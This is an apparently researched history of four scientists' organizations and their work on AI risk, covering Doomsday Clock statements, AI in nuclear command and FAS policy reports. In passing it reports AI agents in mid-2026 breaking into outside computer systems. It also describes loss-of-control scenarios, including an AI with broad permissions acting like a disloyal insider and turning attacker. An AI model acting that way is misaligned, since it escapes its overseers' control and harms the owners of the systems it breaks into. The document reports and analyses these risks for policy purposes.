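# The Federation of American Scientists, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Pugwash and the Union of Concerned Scientists: their shared history and their work on AI risk

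## How the four organizations began and divided the work

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs and the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS) are nonprofit organizations that scientists set up in response to nuclear weapons and military research. Scientists from the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the atomic bomb, founded FAS and the Bulletin in 1945. Pugwash followed in 1957 and UCS in 1969. All four still work on nuclear arms and have since taken up artificial intelligence (AI).

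People who study large-scale risks distinguish catastrophic risks, which threaten national or global harm from which recovery is possible, from existential risks, which threaten human extinction or a collapse from which humanity could not recover. AI bears most directly on nuclear weapons, the organizations' oldest subject, through nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the sensors, links and procedures that a state uses to warn, command and restrain its nuclear forces.

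### A lobby and a newsletter

The scientists' movement, the campaign by Manhattan Project veterans and their colleagues for civilian and international control of atomic energy, had its first text before the bomb fell on Hiroshima. In June 1945 a committee under the physicist James Franck at the project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago sent the Secretary of War a report against using the bomb without warning. Eugene Rabinowitch wrote most of it, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (2017). The committee reasoned that the only real secret of the bomb was that it worked. Physicists elsewhere could find out the rest for themselves, so secrecy would not preserve an American monopoly for long, and only an international agreement could head off an arms race. The report had little effect, as Drueding (2004), in *The Natural Business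 of a Scientist*, notes. (Her thesis leans heavily on Alice Kimball Smith's 1965 book *A Peril and a Hope*, the standard history of the movement.)

After the bombings, scientists at Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos formed associations at their own sites. For two months they said little in public, at the War Department's request. They began to fight the department's atomic energy bill after it reached Congress on October 3, 1945. By October 31, Drueding writes, people from every major Manhattan Project laboratory had gathered in Washington to found the Federation of Atomic Scientists.

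Sources give other founding dates. The Federation of American Scientists gives November 1945 on its page *Our History*. A press report from New York in the Wanganui Chronicle's *Atomic Power* (1945), datelined November 8, describes the federation as already existing, with the support of over 90 percent of 1,300 scientific workers. The end of October or the first days of November therefore seems right. Some sources give 1946, which is also reasonable, because the coalition of site groups had expanded by that January into the Federation of American Scientists, its current name, according to *Scientists and public issues* (1982), an article in the Bulletin.

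The Bulletin had a narrower base. About 200 people, some 90 percent of the Metallurgical Laboratory's scientists, reorganized themselves as the Atomic Scientists of Chicago, according to a catalog note from the American Institute of Physics. Their six-page newsletter first appeared on December 10, 1945. Rabinowitch and the physicist Hyman Goldsmith started it and edited it together until Goldsmith died in August 1949, and Rabinowitch then ran it until his own death in 1973, according to *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 1945-1973*, a guide to a set of the magazine's files from the M.E. Grenander Department of Special Collections and Archives. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History adds the physicist John Simpson as a founder and dates the founding to September. It has probably confused the newsletter with the Chicago association, in which Simpson was a leading figure and which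 began printing the newsletter three months later. The association published the magazine only until March 1949. A separate body, the Educational Foundation for Nuclear Science, took over in April, according to the Michigan State University Libraries catalog.

In *The recent past and foreseeable future of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Mecklin (2025), the magazine's editor in chief, names Einstein and Oppenheimer among its "early leaders, supporters, and contributors". That description is broad enough to be accurate, but neither man founded the magazine. Einstein's formal post in the movement, from 1946, was chair of the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, which raised money. Oppenheimer was less involved. Drueding lists him among the laboratory leaders who already had influence with the government and did not take part, and she disputes Smith's picture of him as a helpful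 elder statesman. In the autumn of 1945 he mostly disagreed with the movement, but he contributed to its book *One World or None* and later chaired the Bulletin's Board of Sponsors.

The usual description, that FAS lobbied and the Bulletin informed the public, is roughly right, though their work overlapped somewhat from the start. On a page about its legacy, the Federation of American Scientists lists legislation and public education as its two original goals.

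### The campaign for the McMahon Act

The War Department's bill, known as the May-Johnson bill after its sponsors, would have put atomic energy under a part-time commission, with a full-time administrator and deputy handling daily operations. The bill allowed military officers to hold those two posts but did not require it. At the Metallurgical Laboratory people assumed that "the administrator would be an army man, his deputy a navy man", as the physicist Herbert Anderson wrote to a colleague at Los Alamos. The commission would have had custody of ores, plants, patents and technical information, and the power to forbid publication at the source. In Drueding's account, the bill's omissions alarmed the scientists most, because its drafters had left no room for a later international agreement and had hardly considered peaceful uses. She does not think the bill was an overt attempt to take military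 control.

The House committee initially gave the bill one day of hearings, October 9, and heard General Leslie Groves, the project's military commander, and other supporters. Two days later Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence signed a telegram endorsing the bill. Arthur Compton, the fourth member of the government's scientific panel, did not sign. Protests from the site groups led to a second day of hearings on October 18, at which Anderson and Leo Szilard testified against the bill. Scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge had worked under strict limits on sharing information and came out of the war distrusting the army. Those at Los Alamos, whom Oppenheimer had let talk freely with one another, were slower to oppose a bill he defended.

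In Washington the federation had a small office and one secretary. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *President's Message*, almost all its founders were rank-and-file scientists in their twenties and thirties, led by Willie Higinbotham, who was in his mid-thirties. Newsweek called them the "reluctant lobby". They visited members of Congress, wrote to newspapers and got others to send telegrams. President Truman withdrew his support for the bill, and by December the Senate would not take it up.

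Senator Brien McMahon of Connecticut, who chaired a new special committee on atomic energy, introduced a substitute bill on December 20. The scientists had taught his committee basic nuclear physics and helped draft the bill. It provided for full-time civilian commissioners and milder secrecy rules, and it stated that a future international agreement would override the law. Groves disliked nearly all of it. According to *The Manhattan Project*, a history on the Atomic Archive site, he objected to weak security, the small military presence, full-time commissioners (he expected more eminent people to accept part-time posts) and civilian custody of atomic weapons.

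The bill was progressing well until February 16, 1946, when news broke of a spy ring in Canada that had passed information about the bomb to the Soviet Union. Letters of support to Congress dwindled almost overnight. On March 12 Senator Arthur Vandenberg proposed a military board with the right to learn about everything before the commission. The Chicago chemist Thorfin Hogness went to Washington and won over General Eisenhower, then the army's chief of staff. With his support, Hogness got a narrower text that limited the board to military applications. Some in the movement thought he could have gotten more if he had asked. The House passed the bill on July 20 with 71 amendments, a conference committee removed most of the important ones, and Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on August 1.

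The scientists got a five-member civilian Atomic Energy Commission, but also much that they had opposed. The early draft had treated atomic information as open until the commission restricted it, but during the spring legislators made it restricted by default. The final act allowed the death penalty for deliberate leaks and gave the FBI wide powers.

The Federation of American Scientists describes itself as "instrumental" in the passage of the McMahon Act and the creation of the National Science Foundation. The historian Stephanie Hinnershitz gives the scientists nearly as much credit in the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, and quotes a legal scholar who in 1948 called them "a major political factor" in the legislation. Briggle, in the encyclopedia entry *Federation of American Scientists*, counts the civilian commission as a major success for supporters of civilian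 control but finds the federation's own effect difficult to assess. His caution seems warranted, because the League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau and the Congress of Industrial Organizations also backed civilian control, and Truman had a critical analysis of the May-Johnson bill from his own assistant. The evidence for the scientists' influence is strongest on the defeat of that bill, where their protest reopened hearings that the committee had already closed. They shared the credit for the McMahon Act and lost most of the fight over secrecy. They failed to achieve international control, which they cared about most, and talks at the United Nations were deadlocked by the spring of 1948.

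The campaign also opened a dispute about whether scientists should give political opinions as scientists or as citizens. Compton wanted members of the movement to make clear that they spoke as citizens. They mostly ignored this in 1945 because they believed that people who had built the bomb had a duty to warn about it. Drueding finds that a few years later, when scientists were losing security clearances and facing questions about their loyalty, the movement was asking members in its own memos to separate fact from political opinion. In Briggle's view, the line between adviser and advocate has been the central question about FAS ever since.

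Historians also credit the federation with defending scientists' rights in the 1950s, which Smith concluded had served civil liberties in general. But the federation shrank as a lobby, and by 1969 it had a budget of roughly $7,000 and a mostly volunteer staff.

### From a manifesto to a meeting

The campaign of 1945 had been aimed at the US government, but international control also required the agreement of at least one other government. On July 9, 1955, when both the United States and the Soviet Union were testing thermonuclear weapons, the philosopher Bertrand Russell released a statement in London now known as the Russell-Einstein Manifesto. Eleven people signed it, nearly all of them scientists, including Einstein, who signed in April, days before he died. They wrote as "members of the species Man, whose continued existence is in doubt", sided with neither bloc, and asked scientists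 to meet and assess the danger.

The meeting took place in July 1957 in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia, where the industrialist Cyrus Eaton had a house. Eaton paid the costs. Twenty-two scientists came from ten countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and China. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had left the Manhattan Project before the bomb was finished, did much of the organizing and remained the central figure for decades. Szilard and Rabinowitch also attended, and Rabinowitch then joined the committee that continued the conferences while he kept editing the Bulletin. Kennette Benedict, a former executive director of the magazine, told Mecklin that Rabinowitch was "a major organizer" of Pugwash. Pugwash's English-language audience and contacts therefore overlapped with the Bulletin's from the first year. On its website, Pugwash still traces its values and principles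 to the manifesto.

Pugwash practices track-two diplomacy, which means unofficial talks between well-connected people from rival states when their governments cannot or will not talk. Participants come as individuals, so they can try out ideas without binding their governments and hear objections in private. They then brief officials at home, who may or may not listen.

Underground tests were the sticking point in negotiations over a nuclear test ban. Seismographs outside the Soviet Union could not always distinguish a small explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors on Soviet soil, which Soviet leaders regarded as a cover for spying. At a Pugwash conference in London in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists jointly proposed sealed automatic seismic stations, or "black boxes", that would record tremors inside a country without foreigners to run them. In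 December the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote to President Kennedy offering to accept three such stations, along with two or three inspections a year.

The main evidence that Pugwash influenced the test ban talks is that Khrushchev took up black boxes within four months of scientists from both sides endorsing them. But Washington wanted more inspections than he would allow, and the two governments never closed the gap. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water but not underground, so it did not need black boxes. Both governments also had other reasons to settle, above all the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 and public anger over fallout. Pugwash probably did shift the Soviet position, but on a question that the negotiators then dropped. The acquaintance between the two groups of scientists may plausibly have made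 the rest of the negotiations easier, though this is very hard to measure. The Nobel Committee gave Rotblat and Pugwash the Peace Prize in 1995 for their whole record, so the prize does not establish what they contributed to any one treaty.

### A new body at MIT

Faculty and students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) founded UCS in 1969, a generation after the atomic bomb. The founders included the physicists Kurt Gottfried and Henry Kendall. In 1968, with the Vietnam War at its height and MIT's own laboratories doing a great deal of military work, faculty had drawn up a statement calling for "a critical and continuing examination of governmental policy" wherever science and technology mattered. They also wanted to turn research "away from the present emphasis on military technology" and toward environmental and social problems.

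The MIT group's aims help explain why it wanted a new organization. The veterans of 1945 had asked who should control a particular technology, while the MIT group asked what scientists, including their own colleagues at MIT, should be working on in the first place. FAS was also in such poor shape that year that there was little for them to join.

Briggle, relying on the memoirs of Jeremy Stone, who became FAS's president in 1970, reports that UCS was FAS's Boston chapter, one of two left from about thirty in the 1950s, and that it became independent when Stone abolished the chapter system. This seems to conflict with the MIT statement, but they could both be true if the new group also served as the federation's local chapter for a year or so. UCS would then be partly an offshoot of FAS. Stone was in a position to know, but this is one person's recollection, and the founding at MIT is better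 documented.

Stone rebuilt FAS from almost nothing. He was its only employee for five years and wrote a monthly newsletter, and membership rose by 450 percent between 1970 and 1974. From the mid-1980s FAS relied more on professional analysts than on famous scientists. UCS meanwhile grew into a campaigning organization with many non-scientist supporters, and worked on reactor safety, climate change and political interference in federal science.

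### Audience, method and money

| Organization | Main audience | Main method | Who belongs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAS | US officials and legislators | Research, policy proposals, published data on weapons and government secrecy | Members, more than 2,000 in the early 2000s |
| Bulletin | The general public, policymakers and scientists | A website, a magazine, public events and the Doomsday Clock, its symbol since 1947 of how close humanity is to destroying itself | Readers, more than 500,000 a month on the website in 2025 |
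| Pugwash | Scientists, diplomats and officials from rival states | Conferences, workshops and private dialogue | Invited participants and national groups |
| UCS | The US public, Congress and federal agencies | Technical analysis joined to campaigns and petitions | Supporters, over 200,000 by the usual count |

UCS has about sixteen times the Bulletin's income. It had revenue of $55.5 million in 2025 and spent $49.8 million, and it had 251 staff in 2023. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *2025 Annual Report* (2025) lists revenue and expenses of $3.5 million each for the fiscal year that ended in June 2025. Donors gave 34 percent of that revenue, foundations gave 19 percent, and the magazine earned 8 percent. Of the four organizations, UCS is also the one whose work ranges furthest from nuclear weapons.

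The figures for FAS are older. Its revenue was about $1.5 million in 2017, but that is a poor guide to its present size because in 2018 it took up what it calls policy entrepreneurship, which means helping outside experts turn ideas into proposals that officials can use. Pugwash relies on a small secretariat and on people who hold posts elsewhere. Small staffs have been normal for most of this history. Mecklin recalls that at the time of the 2011 Fukushima reactor accident, the Bulletin had an editor and perhaps one or two part-timers, and nearly half its board members wrote articles for it.

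### The ties that remain

The most durable working link is the Nuclear Notebook, a regular column that FAS researches and the Bulletin publishes. It estimates how many nuclear weapons each of the nine nuclear-armed states holds. The column began in May 1987 as one page of text and one of charts. Researchers at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, wrote it in its early years, before FAS became involved. Hans Kristensen, who directs FAS's Nuclear Information Project, has long been its lead author. Governments publish little about their arsenals, and Kristensen's team builds its counts from open sources.

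People have also moved between the organizations. Ruth Adams started as Rabinowitch's research assistant, later edited the Bulletin and was active in Pugwash. She then ran the international security program at the MacArthur Foundation, where she hired Benedict in 1987. Rabinowitch's son Victor became a vice president of the foundation and later chaired the Bulletin's board. He persuaded Benedict to take over the magazine in 2005. The foundation funded the Bulletin and scientists who worked through Pugwash, and it gave FAS more than $10 million between 1984 and 2017. For some decades, then, three of the four organizations depended partly on one funder, whose program staff had firsthand knowledge of them.

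John Holdren also held leading roles in both FAS and Pugwash. Frank von Hippel, a physicist who chaired FAS, recalls in Columbia Climate School's *Frank von Hippel Oral History* that Holdren was among the federation's leaders in 1983. Holdren later chaired Pugwash's executive committee. In 1995 the councils of FAS and Pugwash both endorsed a letter in which Hans Bethe, a senior veteran of Los Alamos, called on scientists everywhere to stop work on new nuclear weapons. Joint meetings of Nobel laureates in 2025 and 2026 have renewed this cooperation.

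UCS is the least connected to the other three, though its staff write for the Bulletin. UCS physicist Edwin Lyman argued in the Bulletin in June 2025 that Iran could still build nuclear weapons without further enrichment. The article drew 74,000 views and was one of the magazine's most read that year.

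## The Bulletin: how the Doomsday Clock statements treat AI

The Bulletin takes a collective position once a year, when it sets the Doomsday Clock and publishes a statement explaining the setting. Everything else in the magazine, including articles by members of its own boards, is the view of the people who wrote it. The Clock statements have mentioned AI since 2015, mostly as something that makes other dangers worse, especially nuclear war. They contain little about AI as a danger in its own right.

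### Who sets the Clock

The Clock began in 1947 as a cover image that the editors chose to convey urgency. For a quarter of a century, Rabinowitch decided where the hands stood. He first moved them in October 1949, from seven minutes to midnight to three, after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, according to History Hit's *What is the Doomsday Clock?* A panel took over after he died. The Science and Security Board, a group of outside experts, now sets the Clock every January in consultation with the Board of Sponsors. The sponsors included 18 Nobel laureates in 2014 and eight in 2026.

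The experts debate twice a year, according to History Hit. The Bulletin's *It is 100 seconds to midnight* (2020) reports that they met in Chicago in November 2019 for the January 2020 setting. Mecklin then turns their views into a text. In the Bulletin's *A new abnormal* (2019), Rachel Bronson, who then ran the Bulletin, thanked him for blending "differences in viewpoints and multiple voices into a unified statement". A text written this way is a compromise, so it is likely to be cautious on a subject as disputed as AI.

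Most of the board members listed in the Bulletin's *Closer than ever* (2025) are specialists in nuclear weapons, climate or public health. Daniel Holz, the chair, is an astrophysicist who also founded the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory. Herb Lin works on cyber policy, and Robert Latiff, a retired Air Force general, writes about technology and war. The board's membership also overlaps with the other three organizations. Steve Fetter sits on the UCS board of directors and was once vice chairman of FAS, and in 2019 both co-chairs of the American Pugwash group, Lynn Eden and Steve Miller, were members of the Bulletin's board.

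For decades the Clock was about nuclear war. The magazine ran a cover story on global warming in 1978, but climate change did not affect the Clock's setting until 2007. New technology became the third subject. The board first called it "emerging" technology and since 2019 has mostly used the heading "disruptive technologies", which includes AI, military uses of space and hypersonic missiles.

### Autonomous weapons, 2014 to 2020

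In January 2014, with the Clock at five minutes to midnight, the board was worried about intelligent machines but did not use the term AI. The Bulletin's *Five Minutes Is Too Close* (2014) listed "killer robots" among the emerging dangers. The board pointed out that a robot that could help in a disaster could also be programmed to hunt people. It asked the United Nations for new rules and institutions to deal with such technology before it fueled another arms race.

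AI appeared by name a year later, when the board moved the Clock to three minutes. Eden, Rosner and colleagues (2015), in *Three Minutes and Counting*, wrote on the board's behalf that advances in AI had led "a number of prominent individuals" to worry about "human command and control capabilities in the field". This is ambiguous, because "command and control" usually refers to armies. The board probably had in mind Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, who had both warned in 2014 that people might not be able to control AI itself. If so, the first mention of AI was about loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop them. The board reported other people's concern without saying whether it agreed.

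The Bulletin's spokesperson, Janice Sinclair, said at the time that the board had never before considered information technology in setting the Clock, according to a trade-press article, *A Doomsday Clock reading guide*. The board does not seem to have named AI before, but her claim is not quite right about hacking, because the 2014 statement had already discussed cyber weapons.

After that the board focused on AI's use in weapons. The Bulletin's *It is still three minutes to midnight* (2016) named AI, "particularly for use in robotic weapons", as one of three technologies that could create risk on a global scale, along with biotechnology and cyber technology. In both years the board proposed a very general remedy: institutions to study possible catastrophic misuses of new technologies.

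The board made its boldest early claim about AI in *It is two and a half minutes to midnight* (2017). It wrote that autonomous machines, among which it counted self-driving cars, could become an existential threat "in coming decades" without good governance. It defined existential as dangerous to all of humanity or "to modern civilization as we know it". That definition is much broader than extinction or permanent collapse, and it would cover many catastrophic risks. The one example the board singled out as particularly worrying was again a weapon, the kind that makes "kill" decisions without human supervision.

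The board repeated the warning about such weapons in the Bulletin's *It is 2 minutes to midnight* (2018) and again in 2019, when the Clock stayed at two minutes. In the 2019 statement, the board also called for an international "cooperative system" to manage AI but did not describe one. It discussed information warfare at length in the same statement and blamed it on social media and on leaders who lie, but did not connect any of this to AI.

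In January 2020, the board moved the Clock to 100 seconds to midnight. In that year's statement, it warned that leaders might mistake deepfakes, realistic audio and video forgeries made with AI, for real provocations. It also wrote that corrupted information was more dangerous in combination with new technologies, and put AI first among them.

### Language models and the launch button

In January 2024 the Clock stood at 90 seconds to midnight, and ChatGPT had been public for a little over a year. The Bulletin's *A moment of historic danger* (2024) called the question of whether AI could by itself threaten humanity's existence "highly contested". The board wrote that some respected experts were worried, while others thought the idea speculative and a distraction from harms that AI was already causing.

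It then made its own argument that AI can do physical harm only through a link to a device that changes the physical world. Connecting ChatGPT to a nuclear launch button would certainly endanger humanity, but "the existential threat would be from nuclear weapons, not AI". On this view, people should fear a bad human decision to put AI in charge of something important.

The argument is sound but limited. It is about where to put the blame, which does not change the harm to a person killed by a missile. The board's own text suggests that links between AI and the physical world are common or hard to withhold, because it mentions a laboratory in which robots made new materials using the output of language models. A year later, in the 2025 statement, with the Clock at 89 seconds to midnight, the board widened the condition to include links to "decisions that humans make about that world". The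 condition no longer rules out much, because an AI system that only gives advice would meet it.

The board also changed its position in two opposing ways in 2025. The year before, it had attributed the phrase "highly speculative" to other experts, but now it used the phrase itself to describe the idea that language models could be an existential threat on their own. Yet it added that the dangers, "existential or otherwise, will increase" with each new generation of models.

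It was more definite about military uses. It cited reports of AI in targeting systems in Ukraine and of an Israeli system that drew up target lists in Gaza. Russia had said publicly that it planned to put AI into NC3. The head of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, had said that a human would always make the final decision on nuclear use but that AI might well become part of decision-support systems, which gather and interpret information or recommend a course of action. The board also wrote that AI had raised the risk of terrorists or states designing biological weapons for which no countermeasures exist, but none of the five steps it recommended for reducing biological threats mentioned AI.

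Two details suggest that the board updates the AI passages less carefully than the nuclear ones. In 2024 it reported that the United States planned to deploy thousands of autonomous weapons "in the next two years", and in 2025 it reported the same plan, still with a two-year timeline. In its statement of January 28, 2025, the board also welcomed President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump had revoked eight days earlier.

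### The statement of January 2026

On January 27, 2026, the board moved the Clock from 89 seconds to midnight to 85, the closest it has ever been. The Bulletin's *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) blamed a failure of leadership, above all in the United States, Russia and China. Its opening paragraph lists AI among "apocalyptic dangers", but as a "potential threat", a qualifier it does not apply to nuclear war or climate change.

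The board's main worry about AI was nuclear command. In the section on disruptive technologies, it called the use of AI in logistics and planning relatively benign and its use in command and control more troubling, especially for decisions to fire weapons. Probably its best point about AI in any of these statements was that, even with a human always in the loop, "a too-heavy dependence on black-box systems could present a serious danger". Governments usually answer concerns about AI and nuclear weapons by promising that a person will decide. But missiles arrive within minutes, and a leader with so little time must rely on whatever summary the system provides. If nobody can see how the system reached its conclusion, the leader can't check it in time, and leaving the final decision to a person may provide little protection.

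The supporting evidence is thinner than it was the year before. The board reused its 2025 sentence about the head of Strategic Command, including the word "recently", and no longer mentions Russia's plans for AI in NC3. The section on nuclear risk mentions AI only in passing, in a list of races that also includes the first human settlement on the moon.

The board also raised the unreliability of large language models, which "hallucinate", or present false information as fact. It noted that organizations were using these models in critical processes and that this had caused public debate, but did not say which processes worried it or what might go wrong. Nor did it connect this to its point about black boxes, although a confident false reading of a radar warning is the obvious bad case.

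The statement treats the risk of AI-designed pathogens more seriously in its main text than in its technology section. In the main text, the board presented AI-aided design of germs "to which humans have no effective defenses" as one of four developments in the life sciences that had raised potentially catastrophic risks. In the technology section, it wrote only that "some researchers are concerned" about this, right after crediting AI with better predictions of the structure of proteins and other biological molecules. Different members probably drafted the two passages.

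The corruption of public information gets the most space of any AI topic. The board expected AI to speed up the spread of falsehoods and so make it harder for societies to deal with nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. As an example, it cited AI-generated videos President Trump had shared promoting "medbeds", an imaginary medical technology from a conspiracy theory. It added that Russia and China had used deepfakes in their own campaigns, and that many media platforms were retreating from their promises to moderate content.

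The board now addressed the revocation of the executive order, calling it "a dangerous prioritization of innovation over safety", and wrote that other major powers had similar priorities. It observed that the European Union's AI Act had come into force, but that the US government and industry lobbyists were pressing the EU to delay or weaken it.

Two of the four recommendations at the end mention AI. One is mostly about mirror life, hypothetical bacteria built from mirror-image molecules that might evade natural controls on their growth. In it, the board asked countries to prevent anyone from creating these bacteria and to cooperate on "meaningful measures" against the use of AI to create biological threats. In the other, it asked the United States, Russia and China to hold talks on guidelines for AI in their armed forces, "particularly in nuclear command and control systems". These requests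 are modest, since the board did not ask for a ban on AI in any part of NC3 or a commitment to human control. It asked nothing of AI companies, and it made no recommendation about disinformation or about replacing the executive order it had just defended.

Neither the main text nor the sections on nuclear risk and disruptive technologies discuss loss of control or superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. The board dropped the argument about existential risk that had opened the AI passages of 2024 and 2025, along with the phrase "highly speculative". It now refers to a debate about "potential risks" instead of "possible existential risks", its wording in 2025. Lethal autonomous weapons, its chief worry about AI for years, appear only as "autonomous systems" in a list of military applications.

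The board gave no reason for these omissions. It may have left out existential risk because its members could not agree on it, which would be natural for a text that has to satisfy everyone. It may also have decided that its members knew the most about nuclear command. The 2026 statement does not make clear whether the board still held its 2025 view.

The statement also predates the incidents of mid-2026 in which AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, broke into outside computer systems or otherwise misbehaved. None came close to a catastrophe, but they make it harder to treat loss of control as mere speculation. The board will have its first chance to respond when it next sets the Clock, in January 2027 on its usual schedule.

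Individual authors have taken clearer positions than the board. Lin and the psychologist Paul Slovic argued in October 2026 that AI does not need to be superintelligent to start a nuclear war, which is close to the board's launch-button argument. The title of a September 2026 article, *How the bad science of AI doomerism is good for big business*, is blunter than anything the board has published about people who fear AI. Neither piece represents the Bulletin's position.

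### Criticism of the Clock

The board did not say how much of the four-second move in 2026 was due to AI, and could hardly have done so, because it has no published method for turning its assessments into a time. In 2015 the Bulletin introduced an online "dashboard" with some of the data the board considers, but it does not show how the board weighs them.

The history of the settings does not suggest a hidden formula. Gizmodo's *Doomsday Clock holds steady at five minutes to apocalypse* charted every change up to 2014 and joked that someone must have been "asleep at the switch" in 1962, when the hands did not move despite the Cuban missile crisis. The board generally answers that it follows long-term trends and, in the words of its 2015 statement, does not move the Clock "for light or transient reasons". This policy is reasonable, but the board has not applied it very strictly. In 2017 it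 wrote that one person's statements had not historically influenced its decision, and then moved the Clock 30 seconds, citing among its reasons the statements of a president who had been in office for less than a week.

The moves have also become smaller. Until 2017 the board had never moved the hands by less than a minute. It moved them two minutes in 2015, but all its moves since then, from three minutes to 85 seconds, add up to only 95 seconds. Few people would conclude that danger increased more in 2014 than in the following eleven years combined. The board has less room as the hands get closer to midnight, so each second now has to represent a larger increase in danger. The board more or less admitted this in 2025, when it asked readers to treat a move of even one second as a sign of extreme danger.

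A related criticism is that one number combines risks that have little in common. A nuclear war could start at any time, climate change does its damage over decades, and the worst outcomes from AI depend on systems that may not exist yet. The board seems to assess these risks separately first. In 2016 it wrote that it had found no climate-related reason to change the setting, and left the Clock where it was. But good news in one area can still hide bad news in another, so the hands might not move if the nuclear powers signed a major treaty in a year when AI became much more dangerous. The wording of the statements is therefore a better guide to the board's thinking on AI than the time on the Clock.

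The setting also cannot be tested. The board wrote in 2015 that the probability of global catastrophe was "very high", but it gave no figure or date, so no later event could have proved it wrong. Borenstein (2015) reported in *Atomic Scientists*, for the Associated Press, that other experts found that year's setting far too gloomy. The Bulletin's director acknowledged to him that the disaster it had been warning about since 1947 had not happened. This does not refute the warnings, because the world may have avoided disaster through luck or by heeding them.

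The Bulletin mainly replies that critics expect the wrong thing of the Clock. Alexandra Bell, its president, called the Clock "a metaphor for the amount of danger that we're in" and a call to action, according to UChicago News' *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026), and the Bulletin maintains that it is meant to spur action, not spread fear. The Conversation's *Doomsday Clock moves closer to midnight* (2015) took a similar view from outside the Bulletin, arguing that predictions of doom rarely inform anyone but that good ones can push people to fix things. In 2017 the Bulletin reported that the Clock drew more daily visitors to its website than any other feature.

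This is a good defense of the Clock as publicity, but it fits less well with the note that opens each of these statements, in which the Bulletin calls the Clock a "universally recognized indicator" of the world's vulnerability. For people to use it as an indicator, the board would need to explain what a second measures.

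## FAS: reports and policy proposals on AI

FAS has published much more on AI than the Bulletin's board, which gives the subject a few paragraphs a year. Most of this work came from one project, in which FAS convened specialists and its staff wrote up the discussions. A single report from the project may contain participants' remarks, staff recommendations and essays by outsiders, so readers need some care to tell whose view is whose.

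### The project with the Future of Life Institute

The AI x Global Risk Nexus Project lasted 18 months and ended in May 2026. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *AI x Global Risk Nexus Project*, the project aimed to assess what happens when AI enters already dangerous fields, such as nuclear weapons, biological weapons and cyber warfare, and to find practical ways to reduce the risks. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger control of AI, funded the project and helped run it.

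FAS held six roundtables and six briefings for officials, and more than 300 people attended its workshops, according to the project's final report, *Converging Risks* (2026). The first roundtable, on February 27, 2025, brought 30 people together to discuss NC3. Fifty experts attended one on cybersecurity that July, according to FAS's *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026). In September FAS held a forum in the US Capitol on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual tasks. FAS's *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026) reports that participants discussed what warning signs to look for and how the government could prepare for loss of control.

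The series was supposed to end with a summit, and in March 2026 FAS was still announcing one for May. A gala seems to have taken its place. It was held on May 20 at the International Spy Museum in Washington, with a panel on the final report and awards to the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, two senators and others, according to a press release from the Federation of American Scientists (2026). More than 200 people came. In a first-person account published by the Federation of American Scientists, one of the organizers called the report the project's most important product.

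In that report FAS describes three views of AI. On the "mirage" view, AI is overhyped. On the "normal technology" view, it is powerful but manageable, like electricity. On the "autonomous power" view, it may lead to systems that escape human control. FAS does not choose between them, though it says the mirage view has less bearing on global risk. Unlike the Bulletin's board in 2026, it discusses loss of control at length. It compares an AI system with broad permissions to a disloyal employee, who is dangerous because he already has valid credentials and knows the organization from inside. Poor oversight could turn such a system into an attacker, as well as leave a gap for outside attackers. FAS's recommendations start with more technical expertise in government, followed by better testing, controls on the models themselves, rules for using them in high-risk settings, help for defenders ahead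 of attackers, and preparation for when prevention fails.

The project's main concern about biology was that AI could help someone design, improve or spread a dangerous pathogen. *Converging Risks* says that AI reduces the shortage of information that used to hold attackers back, but that they still have to get materials and do laboratory work that requires hands-on skill. Its proposed defenses include screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring for outbreaks, strengthening public health plans, and giving trusted defenders new AI tools before releasing them widely. These proposals are more specific than what the Bulletin's board asked for in 2026.

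### Is AI like the bomb?

The fullest discussion of nuclear weapons in FAS's work on AI took place on February 10, 2026, when more than 60 people from government, industry, universities, think tanks and foundations met in Washington. FAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) presents three findings from the meeting: the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons is informative but incomplete; the risk varies widely with how AI is used in the nuclear enterprise; and the most urgent gap is institutional, because testing, shared understanding and norms all lag behind the development of new uses.

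Participants easily listed similarities between nuclear technology and AI. Both have civilian and military uses, have absorbed enormous sums, and could set off arms races. But governments built the bomb and have kept tight control of it, while private companies build most AI for commercial customers. Several participants therefore disliked the Washington habit of citing the Manhattan Project as a model for AI. Because the US government is not the main builder of AI, it cannot rely on secrecy or direct control. The risks also differ in kind, since people know roughly what a nuclear weapon does, whereas the risks of AI are uncertain and spread over many uses.

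For these reasons participants doubted that a body modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear material, would suit AI. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace explained the difficulty in an essay that FAS circulated before the meeting. Like the Franck committee in 1945, he holds that secrecy could not have kept the bomb from spreading. Control has instead relied on tracking materials. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, so the IAEA can define a significant quantity, count what a country has and check that none is missing. The closest equivalent for AI is computing power, but nobody can say how much of it makes a dangerous system, because data, training methods and design also matter. Private firms also make and distribute the hardware, while states have always monopolized the nuclear material in weapons programs.

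Panda also expects it to be very hard to find a political bargain for AI like the one in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty. Under that treaty, countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would work toward disarmament. He adds that AI may never have a Hiroshima moment, so other governments might not know at once that a country had made a breakthrough.

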